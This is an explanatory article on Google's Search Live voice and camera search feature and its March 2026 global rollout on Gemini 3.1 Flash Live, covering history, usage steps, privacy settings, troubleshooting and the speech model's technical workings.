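# Google Search Live's worldwide release on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

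## What Search Live is and how it developed before March 2026

Search Live is a feature of Google Search that lets users search by spoken conversation. The user taps the "Live" icon in the Google app on a phone and asks a question aloud. Search Live answers in speech, shows links to web pages on the screen, and takes follow-up questions. With the camera on, the user can also ask about whatever is in front of the phone. Google first showed the feature in May 2025 and offered it only in the United States and India until March 2026. On 26 March 2026, Google expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories. In *Search Live is expanding globally*, Google credited the expansion to a new speech model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which later models have replaced.

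### Its place in Google Search

Search Live runs inside AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers a question with one of Google's Gemini models and allows follow-up questions. According to Google's help page, AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google tested AI Mode early in 2025 in Labs, where volunteers try unfinished Search features, and began opening it to everyone in the United States on 20 May of that year, according to its *AI in Search*. Google's *Supercharging Search for India* puts AI Mode questions at nearly three times the length of traditional searches. Questions that long are tiresome to type on a phone, which is one reason to speak them instead.

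AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above ordinary search results. Google introduced them in 2024, a year before AI Mode. Users do not request them; Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that an overview appears when Google's systems predict that generated text will be especially helpful. On a phone, a user who opens the full overview and types a follow-up question enters AI Mode.

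Google Lens lets people search with a picture, usually by pointing a phone's camera at something. In May 2025, more than 1.5 billion people were using it each month, by Google's count. Lens traditionally worked from a single image, according to PetaPixel's *Google Live Search Uses AI to Answer Questions* (2025), while the technology behind Search Live works continuously from a camera feed. Someone assembling a shelf can move the phone, turn a part over and ask again without taking another picture.

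### Voice search and Gemini Live

Google accepted spoken searches long before Search Live. Variani and Riley (2025), in *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)*, describe the original design as a cascade, in which a speech recognition program transcribed the user's words and the search engine then looked for documents that matched the text. Errors in the transcription carry over into the search. If the program transcribes "Scream painting" as "screen painting", the search engine returns pages about painting screens and typically cannot correct the error to find Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

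To measure how much such mistakes worsen search results, the two researchers collected typical voice queries and had people transcribe them by hand. They ran the flawless transcripts and the machine's transcripts through the same search system, and human raters compared the results. The flawless transcripts did better in every language tested. More surprisingly, languages with fewer transcription errors did not reliably get better search results, so it evidently matters which words the program gets wrong as well as how many.

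By October 2025 Google had moved voice search in several languages to a different design. One neural network converts the sound of the query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second network does the same for documents. Training on pairs of spoken queries and relevant documents pulls the matching vectors close together. The search engine can then find documents whose vectors are near the query's without transcribing the query, and the usual ranking system puts them in order. In Variani and Riley's tests, this design clearly beat the cascade and came close to the results from flawless transcripts.

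The common description of voice search as dictation into a search box is thus partly out of date, but both designs take one utterance and return a ranked list of pages. Search Live instead composes an answer, speaks it, and lets the user ask follow-up questions. AI Mode also has an ordinary microphone button, separate from voice search and Search Live, which the user has to tap before each question.

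Gemini Live is easy to mistake for Search Live because both offer spoken conversation with a Gemini model and have almost the same name. Gemini Live is part of the Gemini app, Google's general-purpose assistant. Hsiao (2024) announced it on 13 August 2024 in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*. It was first available in English to paying subscribers with Android phones. Users could interrupt a reply, pause and come back later, or keep talking with the phone locked. Google suggested using it to brainstorm about jobs or practise for an important conversation. Google soon extended it to more than 40 languages on Android (Google, *New in Gemini*), a range that Search Live did not approach until 2026.

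Search Live and Gemini Live differ mainly in purpose. Android Central's *Google's Search Live conversations in AI Mode are now 'more fluid'* calls them similar but says Search Live aims to connect people with links and websites. It is meant for someone who wants to know which cable goes into a television and to see a web page that confirms it. Gemini Live has moved towards personal tasks. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* describes sorting Gmail by voice and drawing on past conversations.

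### The first versions, May to July 2025

Google previewed Search Live on 20 May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and presented it as a way to bring the live capabilities of Project Astra into Search. Astra is a research project on what a universal AI assistant might do if it could take in the user's surroundings. Its camera and screen sharing had already reached Gemini Live. Google (2025) reported that all Android users had these features and that iPhone users were beginning to get them. Gemini Live users could therefore hold a conversation over a camera feed before any Search user could.

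The I/O demonstration used the phone's camera. According to PetaPixel, Google's example showed someone pointing a phone at a bridge they were building from Popsicle sticks and asking how to make it stronger, and the reply was to use triangular structures. Nobody outside Google could use the feature yet, and the company said it was still in development and would reach Labs users in the following weeks and months.

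What Labs users received first had no camera. On 18 June 2025 Ma (2025), in *Search Live*, announced a voice-only version in the Google app for Android and iOS, for people in the United States who had joined the AI Mode experiment. Liza Ma is a director of product management for Search, and the example was a traveller who asks how to keep a linen dress from wrinkling in a suitcase and then what to do if it wrinkles anyway. Several parts of the later product were already there:

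- web links on the screen during the conversation;
- a transcript button, which showed the reply as text and let the user continue by typing;
- operation in the background, so that the conversation went on while the user was in another app;
- a record in the AI Mode history, from which the user could resume.

A custom version of Gemini with what Ma called advanced voice capabilities produced the answers. Camera input was to follow "in the coming months".

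About six weeks later, on 29 July 2025, Google announced Search Live with video input (the date is from Android Authority's *Google Search is becoming smarter with these AI Mode improvements*, 2025). It was available only on phones, and still only to Labs users in the United States. Users opened Lens in the Google app, tapped the Live icon and talked while pointing the camera. Google's *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* stresses that the video feed could show different angles and objects in motion, which a single photograph can't.

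Sources disagree about when Search Live began because it launched in these two steps. TechWyse's *Google Expands Search Live to 200+ Countries* says it first launched in July 2025, but the correct date is June. Ma's announcement is dated 18 June, and a day later Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Talk & Listen Version Of Search Live In Labs* (2025) reported that the voice version was reaching users and that the camera version was still some months off. When the camera version arrived, Search Engine Land's *Google Search Live video goes live* noted that the audio-only version had come out the month before. Readers who think of Search Live as a camera feature will take July as the start, but that date is correct only for the camera version.

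### Release in the United States and India

Search Live left Labs on 24 September 2025, when Google opened it in English to everyone in the United States. The release mainly widened access, since the experiment already included voice and camera. Users could now start it in two ways. If they tapped the Live icon under the search bar, they began with voice and could turn the camera on. If they came from Lens, camera sharing was already on, so they could share their view by accident.

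Google's *5 ways to get real-time help by going Live with Search* suggested small domestic uses. A user might point the phone at the back of a home theatre system and ask which cable goes where, without looking up the model number, or show it several board games at once and ask which would suit the group. Google published no count of users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put the number of people in the United States with the Google app at an estimated 100 million but gave no basis for the estimate, which would include people who could open Search Live but never did.

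Search Live expanded to India next. Storyboard18's *India to be first country outside U.S* (2025) reported the planned expansion on the morning of 24 September, and C# Corner's *Google Expands AI Mode to 7 New Indian Languages* (2025) dates the launch to 8 October. Indian users could speak English or Hindi and use the camera from the start. The rollout was gradual, with more people due to get access over the following weeks.

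Google said it made this choice because India had its largest user base in the world for both voice and visual search. It called people there "power users of multimodal search", meaning search by voice and picture as well as text. Google's later *India's Year in Search 2025* (2025) supports the claim about visual search, reporting that more people use Lens each month in India than in any other country. Google's statement is the only evidence for the claim about voice search, and it gave no figures. Storyboard18 noted that India is also Google's largest market by number of users, so a large total for voice search may partly reflect the size of the market and does not necessarily mean that the average Indian user speaks to Search more than users elsewhere do.

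Competition may also have played a part, although Google did not give it as a reason. Perplexity, which makes an AI answer engine, was offering a free year of its paid tier to customers of the telecom operator Bharti Airtel, and OpenAI had introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan for India at 399 rupees a month.

Search Live launched in India in two languages. In the same announcement, Google said it was adding seven more Indian languages to AI Mode, including Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, for a total of nine with English and Hindi. Tamil speakers would soon be able to type questions to AI Mode in Tamil, but they could not yet use the language for spoken conversations in Search Live.

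### The speech model of December 2025

Search Live had a native audio model before Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Such a model takes in and produces sound directly, without separate programs for transcription and speech synthesis. Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio on 12 December 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini is getting even better at handling natural conversations* (2025). Xu and Sainath, in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, wrote that it had started rolling out in both Gemini Live and Search Live, bringing native audio to Search Live "for the first time". Their wording implies that earlier versions of Search Live had produced speech another way, probably with a separate synthesis program, though Google had not described the method.

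For users, the difference was in how the replies sounded. Google's *You can now have more fluid and expressive conversations* announced a more natural voice and answers at the speed the user chooses, which helps someone following instructions while using both hands. It gave no indication that the answers would be more accurate.

That post also gave the update a narrower scope than Xu and Sainath did. It said the update would reach all Search Live users in the United States over the following week, but did not mention India, where the feature had been running for two months. It is therefore uncertain whether Indian users had native audio before March 2026. For American users, at least, the March model replaced one that already worked directly with sound.

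### The eve of the worldwide release

After India, Search Live launched in no other country that winter. In the week before the March release, Engadget reported that it had gone worldwide, then added a retraction from Google a few hours later. Engadget's *Google is testing Search Live in more markets* quotes Google as saying that the feature "remains available in the US and India" and reports that the company apologised for a miscommunication and was testing it in other markets. The withdrawn article had already given a figure of more than 200 countries and territories, so Google had evidently settled its plan and the report was wrong only about the timing.

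Search Live was officially available only in the United States, in English, and in India, in English and Hindi, though some people elsewhere may have had it through those tests. AI Mode, the service it ran inside, had been available in more than 180 countries since at least the previous September.

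## What the March 2026 release delivered and how to use it

On 26 March 2026, Google extended Search Live to "all languages and locations where AI Mode is available", which covers more than 200 countries and territories. Users in the new countries got voice and camera together. Google called the new speech model "inherently multilingual" but did not say how many languages Search Live now supported or how many people had used it.

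*AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) announced on 7 October 2025 that AI Mode was launching in more than 40 additional countries and territories, for a total of over 200. The March 2026 release expanded Search Live from two countries to more than 200. People in those places could already question AI Mode by typing, tapping the microphone or uploading a picture, so the release added spoken conversation rather than bringing Google's AI answers to new countries.

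Before the March release, Search Live already worked in India in both Hindi and English, and the release added more Indian languages, as IANS's *Google expands Search Live globally, now available in additional Indian languages* reports. Some press reports got this wrong. PPC Land (2026) wrote that users no longer needed to speak English to use the feature, and left the Indian launch out of its timeline.

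### Where it works and who can use it

The figure of more than 200 includes many places that few people would call countries. In mid-April 2026, Google's availability list for AI Mode had about 235 entries, including separate ones for the Canary Islands, which are part of Spain, and Bouvet Island, which is uninhabited. The list included Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but not mainland China, Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

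The most surprising absence was France, along with French overseas territories such as Réunion and New Caledonia. AI Mode supported French, and Canadians could use Search Live in French from the first day, but people in France could not use it. In October 2025 Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of Search, had blamed "regulatory uncertainty in France", according to the technology site Thurrott, but he did not say which rules he meant. PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* points to French law on paying publishers for their content, and dates the launch of AI Mode in France to 22 July 2026. Search Live presumably arrived at the same time, since Google had tied its availability to AI Mode's, but PPC Land's account of the launch post mentions only AI Mode and AI Overviews.

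Travellers can lose access when they cross a border. In May 2026 a user in France asked Google's help forum why AI Overviews had disappeared, and an experienced contributor replied that their availability depends on where the person is, regardless of the account's home country. The same probably holds for Search Live.

Search Live works in the Google app on Android and iOS. Three weeks before the release, Google's help page, *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search*, restricted it to users aged 18 and over. The March announcement did not mention age, so there is no reason to think Google dropped the limit. Users need to let Google save their search history if they want to resume old conversations. On a work account, an administrator may have turned that history off.

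### A session from start to finish

On both Android phones and iPhones, the user starts by tapping Live in the Google app. The help page lists the following controls for Android phones.

1. Open the Google app and tap Live under the search bar. Someone who has been typing in AI Mode can tap Live there and continue aloud.
2. To start with the camera already on, open Google Lens instead and tap Live below the shutter button.
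3. Ask the question aloud and listen to the answer.
4. Tap Wave to interrupt a reply, then add a detail, ask a follow-up or change the subject.
5. Tap Video to turn the camera on, and tap it again to stop sharing. Mute controls only the microphone.
6. Tap Transcript to read the conversation. This ends the spoken session and opens it as an AI Mode thread, where the user can type the next question or tap Live to speak again.
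7. Tap a link to read the page behind an answer, or Exit to finish.

The transcript button ends the session, so it is a poor way to check a word in the middle of a task. The links can also be awkward to find while the camera is on. Rao (2026), in *Google app's Search Live is gearing up for a design overhaul*, notes that the camera view fills the screen and can make other controls hard to spot. Rao found a test version of the app with a smaller, movable camera window and no transcript button, though transcripts were still available in the AI Mode history. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, reported on 2 December that Google is also adding visual replies to the spoken ones, so the screen may soon look different.

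A user can keep talking after leaving the app or locking the phone if two settings are on. "Continue in background", in the Search Live settings, keeps the conversation from ending when the user swipes up or the screen locks. The phone must also allow notifications from Search Live, because the notification has the buttons for muting, interrupting and ending the session. Tapping the notification brings back the full screen.

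The camera turns off when the user leaves the app or the screen locks, and it stays off until the user taps Video again.

To return to a conversation, the user opens AI Mode history from the corner of the AI Mode screen and picks the thread. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the saved transcript includes the sources Search Live cited, so the user can find links they missed.

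### Google's shelving example

In Google's March example, a person installing a new shelving unit turns on the camera to show Search the parts. Google did not publish a full conversation, but one might go like this.

The user has the unit in pieces on the floor and starts by asking aloud what tools the job requires. Speech is enough here because the question includes all the information Search Live needs. It is also enough for a general follow-up, such as which wall plugs suit plasterboard, as long as the user knows the wall is plasterboard.

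Voice alone becomes less reliable when the user cannot name a part, because a description like "the small metal piece with two holes" might fit several parts in the bag. The user can tap Video, hold the piece beside the upright and ask where it goes and which way round. If the answer is vague, the user can turn the piece over or show the diagram in the instruction leaflet, then ask again.

Once both hands are busy, the user can prop the phone up to keep the work in the camera's view, or put it down and continue by voice. If the screen locks, Search Live will have no picture to go with a later question about "this screw". It's sensible to tap Mute before drilling.

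A camera cannot show pipes or cables behind the wall, so the user needs a detector before drilling. A spirit level is a more reliable way to check that the shelf is straight. The safe load depends on the unit, the fixings and the wall, and a figure Search Live gives aloud may be wrong, so the user should open the manufacturer's page from the links or search for the model number.

Once the unit is up, the user can show the brackets to the camera and ask whether anything looks loose or upside down. That might catch an obvious mistake, but pulling gently on the shelf is a better test. If the account saves history, the user can reread the transcript when the second unit arrives.

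### When another tool is better

Typed AI Mode is better when the exact characters matter, as with a part number or an unusual surname, or when the user is somewhere too loud or too quiet to talk. It also works on a computer and accepts PDFs, so someone with the shelving manual as a file can upload it instead of holding pages up to a phone. According to Google, in April 2026 signed-in users in many countries could select the Gemini 3 Pro model for difficult questions, in English and with a daily limit.

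Typed AI Mode also suits a comparison of five products, which is easier to follow on a screen than by ear. Ordinary search is quicker for anyone who already knows which page they want, such as a bank's login page or a government form. It also suits anyone who wants to compare several accounts of a disputed subject.

Gemini Live is more useful than Search Live when the problem is on the phone itself. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains how to share the phone's screen as well as its camera, so a user can ask about a confusing settings menu while looking at it. The Search Live help page describes only camera sharing. Muting a Gemini Live chat turns off the microphone but leaves camera or screen sharing on.

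### What Google keeps, and how to delete it

Google changed its rules on saved data about three months after the release, and more people now have their recordings saved by default. In March, a general setting called Web & App Activity controlled Search history. In June, Google began replacing it, for Search and related services, with Search Services History, which has a Save Media option that covers images, files, audio and video. Google was introducing the change gradually, and accounts without the new settings stayed under Web & App Activity.

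| What the user provides | Rules in March 2026 | Rules under the new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Google saved them if Web & App Activity was on | Google saves them if Search Services History is on |
| Voice recordings | Google saved them only if the user had also turned on a separate audio setting | Google saves them if Save Media is also on |
| Camera images | Google published no clear rule for Search Live | Save Media covers video, but Google does not specify what it keeps from the Search Live camera |

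The most important change is to the default for voice recordings. Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity* states that the older audio setting was off unless the user turned it on. In a June email published by Search Engine Roundtable, Google told users that Save Media would be on if their Web & App Activity was on. Google could therefore be saving voice recordings from someone who had never agreed to it, and that person would have to uncheck a box in the new settings to stop it.

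In March, Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity* came closest to covering Search Live's camera images. It described a setting, off by default, for images from Google Lens and a few other services, but Search Live was not on the list. Google's newer pages include "recordings from Search Live" among saved media. Google has not explained whether this means the whole camera feed, a few still frames or only the sound. Until it does, it is safer for users to assume that Google may save whatever the camera shows, and to keep letters, bank cards and other people's faces out of view.

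Users can have Google delete their history automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or keep it indefinitely, according to iGeeksBlog's *Google Search is now saving some of your uploads*. These periods do not apply to data that Google has already selected for training its AI models. Google separates that data from the account and keeps it for up to four years, even if the user deletes the original.

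Google allows trained reviewers, including staff of outside contractors, to look at some searches and AI responses, for example to judge whether an answer was inaccurate or harmful. Google first separates the data from the user's account and uses filters to remove identifying details. It promises to ask permission before sharing saved media with contractors to improve its models, but makes no such promise about text, which presumably includes transcripts of spoken conversations. Under the older rules, reviewers listened to and transcribed samples of the recordings that users had chosen to save.

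Turning off Save Media stops Google from saving new recordings, but Google keeps saving transcripts unless the user also turns off Search Services History. With both off, Google does not use new conversations for training, with one exception. If the user sends feedback about an answer, Google may use it for training, and feedback on Search Live includes the conversation transcript and its search results. Turning off Save Media may also prevent the user from asking about a song they identified earlier, according to the technology site 9to5Google.

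To delete a transcript, the user opens AI Mode history, taps the menu beside the thread and chooses Delete. "Delete all" clears the whole history. Deleted items can remain visible for up to a day in My Activity, the page where Google lists what it has saved to an account. To find recordings, the user opens My Activity, selects Search Services History and then "View and delete saved history". An audio icon marks each item with a recording. Google's instructions don't make clear whether deleting a thread also removes its recording, so users may want to check both places.

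When history is off, Google still processes what the user says and shows so that it can answer. It may also "temporarily" use recent searches to improve the results, but Google doesn't specify in its help pages how long.

### When something goes wrong

Background noise is the most likely cause of speech problems. Google warns that a saved recording may have no transcript if there was too much noise, and the same noise can presumably interfere with a live question. It can help to hold the phone closer, mute it between questions, and rephrase the part that went wrong. If an answer seems unrelated to the question, the transcript may show which word Search Live misheard, and typing that word is often quicker than repeating it.

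Noise or a remark to someone else in the room can also cut off a reply. Android Authority found a setting called "Interrupt Live responses" in a test version of the Google app. With it off, Search Live finishes its reply even if someone speaks. Users who have the setting will find it in the three-dot menu on the Search Live screen. Others can mute the microphone while they listen.

Poor framing can also lead Search Live to give a fluent answer about the wrong object. Showing one thing at a time in good light helps, as does moving closer for small print. Before relying on advice about a part, the user can ask Search Live to describe what is in view, and move the camera if it describes something else. If Search Live doesn't seem to be getting any video, it is usually because the camera turned off after the screen locked.

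Search Live needs an internet connection, and Google's help page doesn't explain what to do when a session drops. The user can wait for a signal, then open the thread in AI Mode history and tap Live to continue. This works only if the account saves history; otherwise the user has to start again and repeat the details. If a session ends whenever the user leaves the app, the connection is probably not the cause, and turning on "Continue in background" should fix it.

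If the Live button is missing, the user can first check whether AI Mode is available in their current country, then update the Google app and confirm that they are using it rather than a browser. The age limit may explain why a teenager doesn't have the button when a parent does. On a work or school account, the administrator may have restricted Search services, which the user can check by trying a personal account.

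## How a spoken question becomes a spoken answer

Suppose a user points a phone at a houseplant and asks, "Why are the leaves on this one going yellow, and is it safe with a cat in the house?" Search Live has to detect that the question is over, connect "this one" with the plant in the picture, search the web and reply aloud within a few seconds. Google has published little about how Search Live does this, but it describes the underlying speech models in far more detail for outside developers, who use them through the Live API. That documentation is the best available guide, though Search Live may use different settings.

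### The older chain of three programs

Voice assistants traditionally used three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turned the question into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Before its native audio update, Search Live probably also generated text and then converted it to speech, as TechRepublic's *Google Search Live Gets a Gemini Audio Upgrade for Smoother Replies* implies.

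Each program adds delay because it needs output from the one before. The recogniser may revise its last few words until the user stops talking, so the language model usually waits for the final text. The synthesiser needs at least a phrase before it can produce natural intonation. Engineers can overlap the work, for example by having the synthesiser start on the first sentence while the language model writes the next, but some delay remains.

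The chain also loses whatever the recogniser leaves out of the text. "It's safe with a cat" can be a statement or a question depending on the speaker's pitch, which the language model never receives. A long pause before a plant's name suggests the user is unsure of it, but the transcript may show only the name. If someone uses an English plant name in a Hindi sentence, a recogniser set to Hindi may write down the nearest-sounding Hindi word instead. As with "Scream painting" in voice search, the later programs have no recording to check.

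Developers may still choose the chain because they can read the text that passes between the programs, which makes faults easier to trace, and because they can replace the synthesiser without retraining the language model.

### Sound as tokens

A native audio model does the work of all three programs. Schaeff (2026), in *From Transcription to Live Music*, a talk on Google DeepMind's audio models, distinguishes the two designs by where the reasoning happens. The chain uses a text model for reasoning, placed between the two speech programs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did the reasoning inside the audio model, which returned speech together with a transcript.

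The model takes in and produces sound, pictures and text as small units called tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a text token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The Live API takes in microphone sound at 16,000 measurements per second and counts each second as 25 tokens. One token therefore covers 640 measurements, or 40 milliseconds, which is shorter than most syllables.

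The 19-word question about the plant would take roughly 24 to 32 tokens as text, but it takes 150 as six seconds of audio. The audio tokens can carry what a transcript omits, such as pitch, pace, pauses and noise in the room. *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) reports that the March model was better than its predecessor at recognising pitch and pace, and at separating relevant speech from traffic or a television.

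Search Live users could not count on the model to respond to their mood. Wu and Ding (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that it could adjust its replies to frustration or confusion, but they were describing Google's customer service product. The Live API has a setting for this, "affective dialogue", but Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists it among the features the March model did not yet support.

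Schaeff's demonstration showed how a model can carry a way of speaking from one language to another. He had told Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to use a friendly Irish accent, then asked in German for a poem. It introduced the poem in English and recited it in German, still with the Irish accent. No separate synthesiser had to change language, but the accent instruction also affected the German, which he had not intended.

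Search Live produces the transcript alongside the speech, so the transcript is weaker evidence of what went wrong than it would be in the chain. In August 2026 Google began using a separate transcription model in Search Live, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). That model can remove "ums" and tidy the wording. If it writes the Search Live transcript, as seems likely, a wrong word there may be a transcription error that never affected the answer. A correct word in the transcript also doesn't prove that the speech model interpreted it correctly.

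### Taking turns

A Live API session is a connection that stays open while sound travels in both directions. The phone sends the question in small pieces as the user speaks, and can start playing the reply before the model has finished producing it.

The system uses voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence, to determine when to reply. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains the two main settings. One includes a little sound from just before the detected start of speech, so that the first syllable is not cut off. The other sets how much silence ends the user's turn. Its default is about 800 milliseconds, and Google recommends 500 to 800.

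No silence limit is ideal. If the user stops for a full second after "yellow" to look for the cat, the model may answer only the first half of the question. A longer limit would prevent that but delay every reply, and Google warns that a wait of two seconds or more feels slow. A limit of 100 or 200 milliseconds is worse, because ordinary pauses split a sentence into fragments and the model loses the connection between them.

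A developer can avoid some of the delay by having the phone detect the end of speech and signal the server immediately. The server then skips its own wait, and its silence detection is the fallback if the phone misses the end. This works only if the phone reliably distinguishes a pause from the end of speech.

The same detection handles interruptions. When the user speaks over a reply, the server cancels whatever it has not yet sent, along with any tool calls still waiting for a result. The app has to stop playback and clear any stored audio. The session history keeps everything the server had already sent, which may include words the phone never played. If the user then asks about "the last thing you said", they may therefore mean a different sentence from the last one in the history.

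### What the camera adds

The Live API receives video as still images, at most one per second. Each image goes into the same context as the sound. The context is everything the model can take into account at once, including earlier questions and replies, and it lets the model match "this one" to a plant in the picture.

At one frame per second, a user who holds a leaf still for three seconds gets about three chances at a clear picture. A quick sweep along a windowsill may produce one blurred frame or miss a plant. The API is also poorly suited to anything that depends on fast movement, such as the pattern of a blinking warning light. Google has stressed that Search Live can show objects in motion, but it has not published the frame rate Search Live uses. Users are most likely to get a good answer if they pause on each object.

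By default, the previous model included only the input from periods of activity in each turn. The March model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, included detected speech and every video frame, even those captured when nobody spoke. Including the silent frames helps a user who shows the whole plant before asking about it, but it also uses up context. Google advised developers who streamed video constantly to consider sending frames only while there was sound, to avoid extra costs.

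### How the model searches the web

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, more than a year before its release. It could probably have given a sensible answer about yellow leaves from training alone, but it needed the web to answer questions about a recent product recall or a shop's opening hours.

A model gets outside information through a tool call, in which it stops speaking and produces a structured request, such as a set of search terms. Other software runs the request and adds the results to the context, and the model uses them to compose its reply. Xu and Sainath reported that the December 2025 model had become better at recognising when to fetch information and at working it into speech. The Live API offered Google Search as one of the tools for the March model.

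Search Live also uses AI Mode's query fan-out. Ma wrote that the technique brings a wider and more diverse set of web pages to the user's screen. Google has not published the searches behind a real Search Live conversation, but if the model identified the houseplant as a peace lily, the question might produce these:

| Illustrative search | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| peace lily lower leaves turning yellow | The common causes |
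| peace lily overwatered or underwatered signs | A way to tell two likely causes apart |
| is peace lily toxic to cats | The answer about safety |
| cat chewed peace lily what to do | Advice if the cat has already eaten some |

Running searches in parallel saves time. If these four searches took 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 seconds, running them one after another would take 1.8 seconds, while running them in parallel would take 0.6 seconds.

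The model then has to reduce several pages to a few spoken sentences. The answer might be that the plant looks like a peace lily, that yellow lower leaves often come from too much water, and that the plant should stay out of the cat's reach. The screen could show links to a plant care guide and a veterinary page with the details left out of the spoken answer.

All four searches in this example depend on the same identification, so comparing their results won't reveal a mistake in it. If the plant is something else, every search returns pages about the wrong species, and those pages may agree perfectly. Peace lilies irritate a cat's mouth, while true lilies can cause fatal kidney failure. Dropping "peace" and searching for "lily toxic to cats" could therefore return alarming advice about a different plant. Mistaking a true lily for a peace lily would be far more dangerous.

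### The March model's specification and context

Google based Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, according to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026). The model accepted audio, images, video and text, with a context of up to 128K tokens, and produced audio and text, with up to 64K tokens of output. The developer documentation gives the exact limits as 131,072 and 65,536 tokens. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and known limitations, so it gives little idea of what Google changed to make a fast speech model.

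Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* lists rates of 25 tokens per second for sound and 258 for video, or 283 together. Dividing 131,072 by each rate gives the following estimates of how much conversation would fit.

| Input | Tokens per second | Time to fill the context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Voice alone | 25 | about 87 minutes |
| Camera alone, with nobody speaking | 258 | about 8.5 minutes |
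| Voice with camera | 283 | about 7.7 minutes |

These are upper estimates for continuous input, because the model's replies and any text also take up space. Google's general guide to tokens gives slightly higher rates, 32 tokens per second for audio and 263 for video, which would reduce the times to about 68 minutes for voice and 7.4 minutes for voice with camera. At either set of rates, the context fills roughly ten times as fast with the camera on.

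Google's *Session management with Live API* limits sessions to 15 minutes for voice alone and 2 minutes for voice with video, unless the developer turns on compression. At the Live API rates, sessions of those lengths would use only about 17% and 26% of the context. Google attributes the limits to the size of the context but doesn't show its calculation. The two-minute limit is close to the 116 seconds that voice and video would take to fill a context of 32,768 tokens, so it may date from an earlier model with a smaller context.

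A developer's report on the December 2025 model also suggests that the 15-minute limit is not exact. The developer described sessions of 27 and 51 minutes without compression in *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum. Even 51 minutes of continuous sound comes to 76,500 tokens, well within the 128K context.

When a conversation outgrows the context, Google warns that the model may slow down or make things up, or that the session may end. Compression prevents this by discarding or summarising the oldest turns. By default, it starts when the context is 80% full and cuts the contents to half that amount. With voice and camera running continuously, compression would start after about six minutes and leave roughly the latest three minutes intact. If Search Live works similarly, a user who showed it the plant's label at the beginning may need to show it again.

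The connection lasts only about ten minutes. An app can keep a session going without the user noticing by opening a new connection before the old one closes, or after the phone switches from Wi-Fi to 5G. The developer has to turn this option on.

### Why more reasoning means a longer silence

The March model had four thinking levels (minimal, low, medium and high) that controlled how much it reasoned before it replied. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes this reasoning as internal. The model produces it as tokens, as it does the reply, but the user doesn't hear them.

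At an invented speed of 200 tokens per second, 50 tokens of reasoning would add a quarter of a second before the model spoke, and 1,000 would add five seconds. This would come on top of the 1.4 seconds the user has already waited in the plant example, with 0.8 seconds of silence to end the turn and 0.6 seconds for the searches. Google made minimal the default for the March model to keep the delay as short as possible.

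A harder question may still be worth a longer wait. If someone asks which of three plants would grow in a dark room, be safe for a cat and survive a month without watering, the model has to check each plant against all three conditions. At a low thinking level, it may answer quickly but overlook a condition.

Developers can make the wait less noticeable by having the model speak before it looks something up. In another of Schaeff's demonstrations, a Gemini Live model played a radio DJ and passed song requests to a separate music model. It told him to get ready and kept talking as the DJ before the song arrived. Before a search, a model could similarly say, "Let me check whether that plant is safe for cats." This shortens the time to first audio, the delay between the end of the question and the first sound of the reply, but the useful part of the answer comes no sooner.

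The March model had to finish any such phrase before it called a developer's tool, because it could not continue its reply until the tool returned a result. Gemini 3.8 Live, which Search Live adopted in September 2026, can keep talking while a tool runs. Developers can choose whether a result interrupts the conversation, waits for a gap or enters the context silently. A related model, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, can also reason in the background after it finishes a spoken turn. Schwartz reports that Gemini 4 Live further shortens the time to first audio and offers an optional high thinking level.

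### What Google has not said about Search Live

Ma wrote that the custom version of Gemini in the first Search Live was built on Search's "quality and information systems". "Custom" could mean that Google trained a special model, or that it gave a standard model custom instructions and access to Search. Google also did not explain in March 2026 how the version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in Search differed from the one it offered developers.

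| | Live API with the March model | Search Live |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | An optional tool | Part of the service, with query fan-out |
| Thinking level | Minimal by default; developers could change it | Not published |
| End of a question | About 0.8 seconds of silence by default | Not published |
| Camera | At most one frame per second | Not published |
| Session length | 15 minutes, or 2 with video, without compression | Not published |
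| Interruption | The user speaks over the reply | The user taps Wave; a setting in a test version suggests that speech also works |

Claims about Gemini Live do not supply the missing details about Search Live, even though both products used the same model. Wu and Ding wrote that Gemini Live had become faster and could follow a conversation for twice as long as before, but they said only that Search Live's responses were more helpful and natural. Google may have set up the two products differently, since Search Live has to retrieve and display web pages as well as talk.

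To test how long Search Live retains what the camera showed, a user could hold up a note with an unusual number, talk about other things for ten minutes with the camera on, and then ask for the number. A correct answer would show that Search Live had retained the number, but not whether it had kept the picture or only a summary.

The thinking level is harder to infer from outside, because a search or a poor connection can also slow a reply. Of the missing settings, it matters most for judging the March model, which scored much better in Google's published tests at the high level than at the minimal one.

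## Judging the speech model by its published tests

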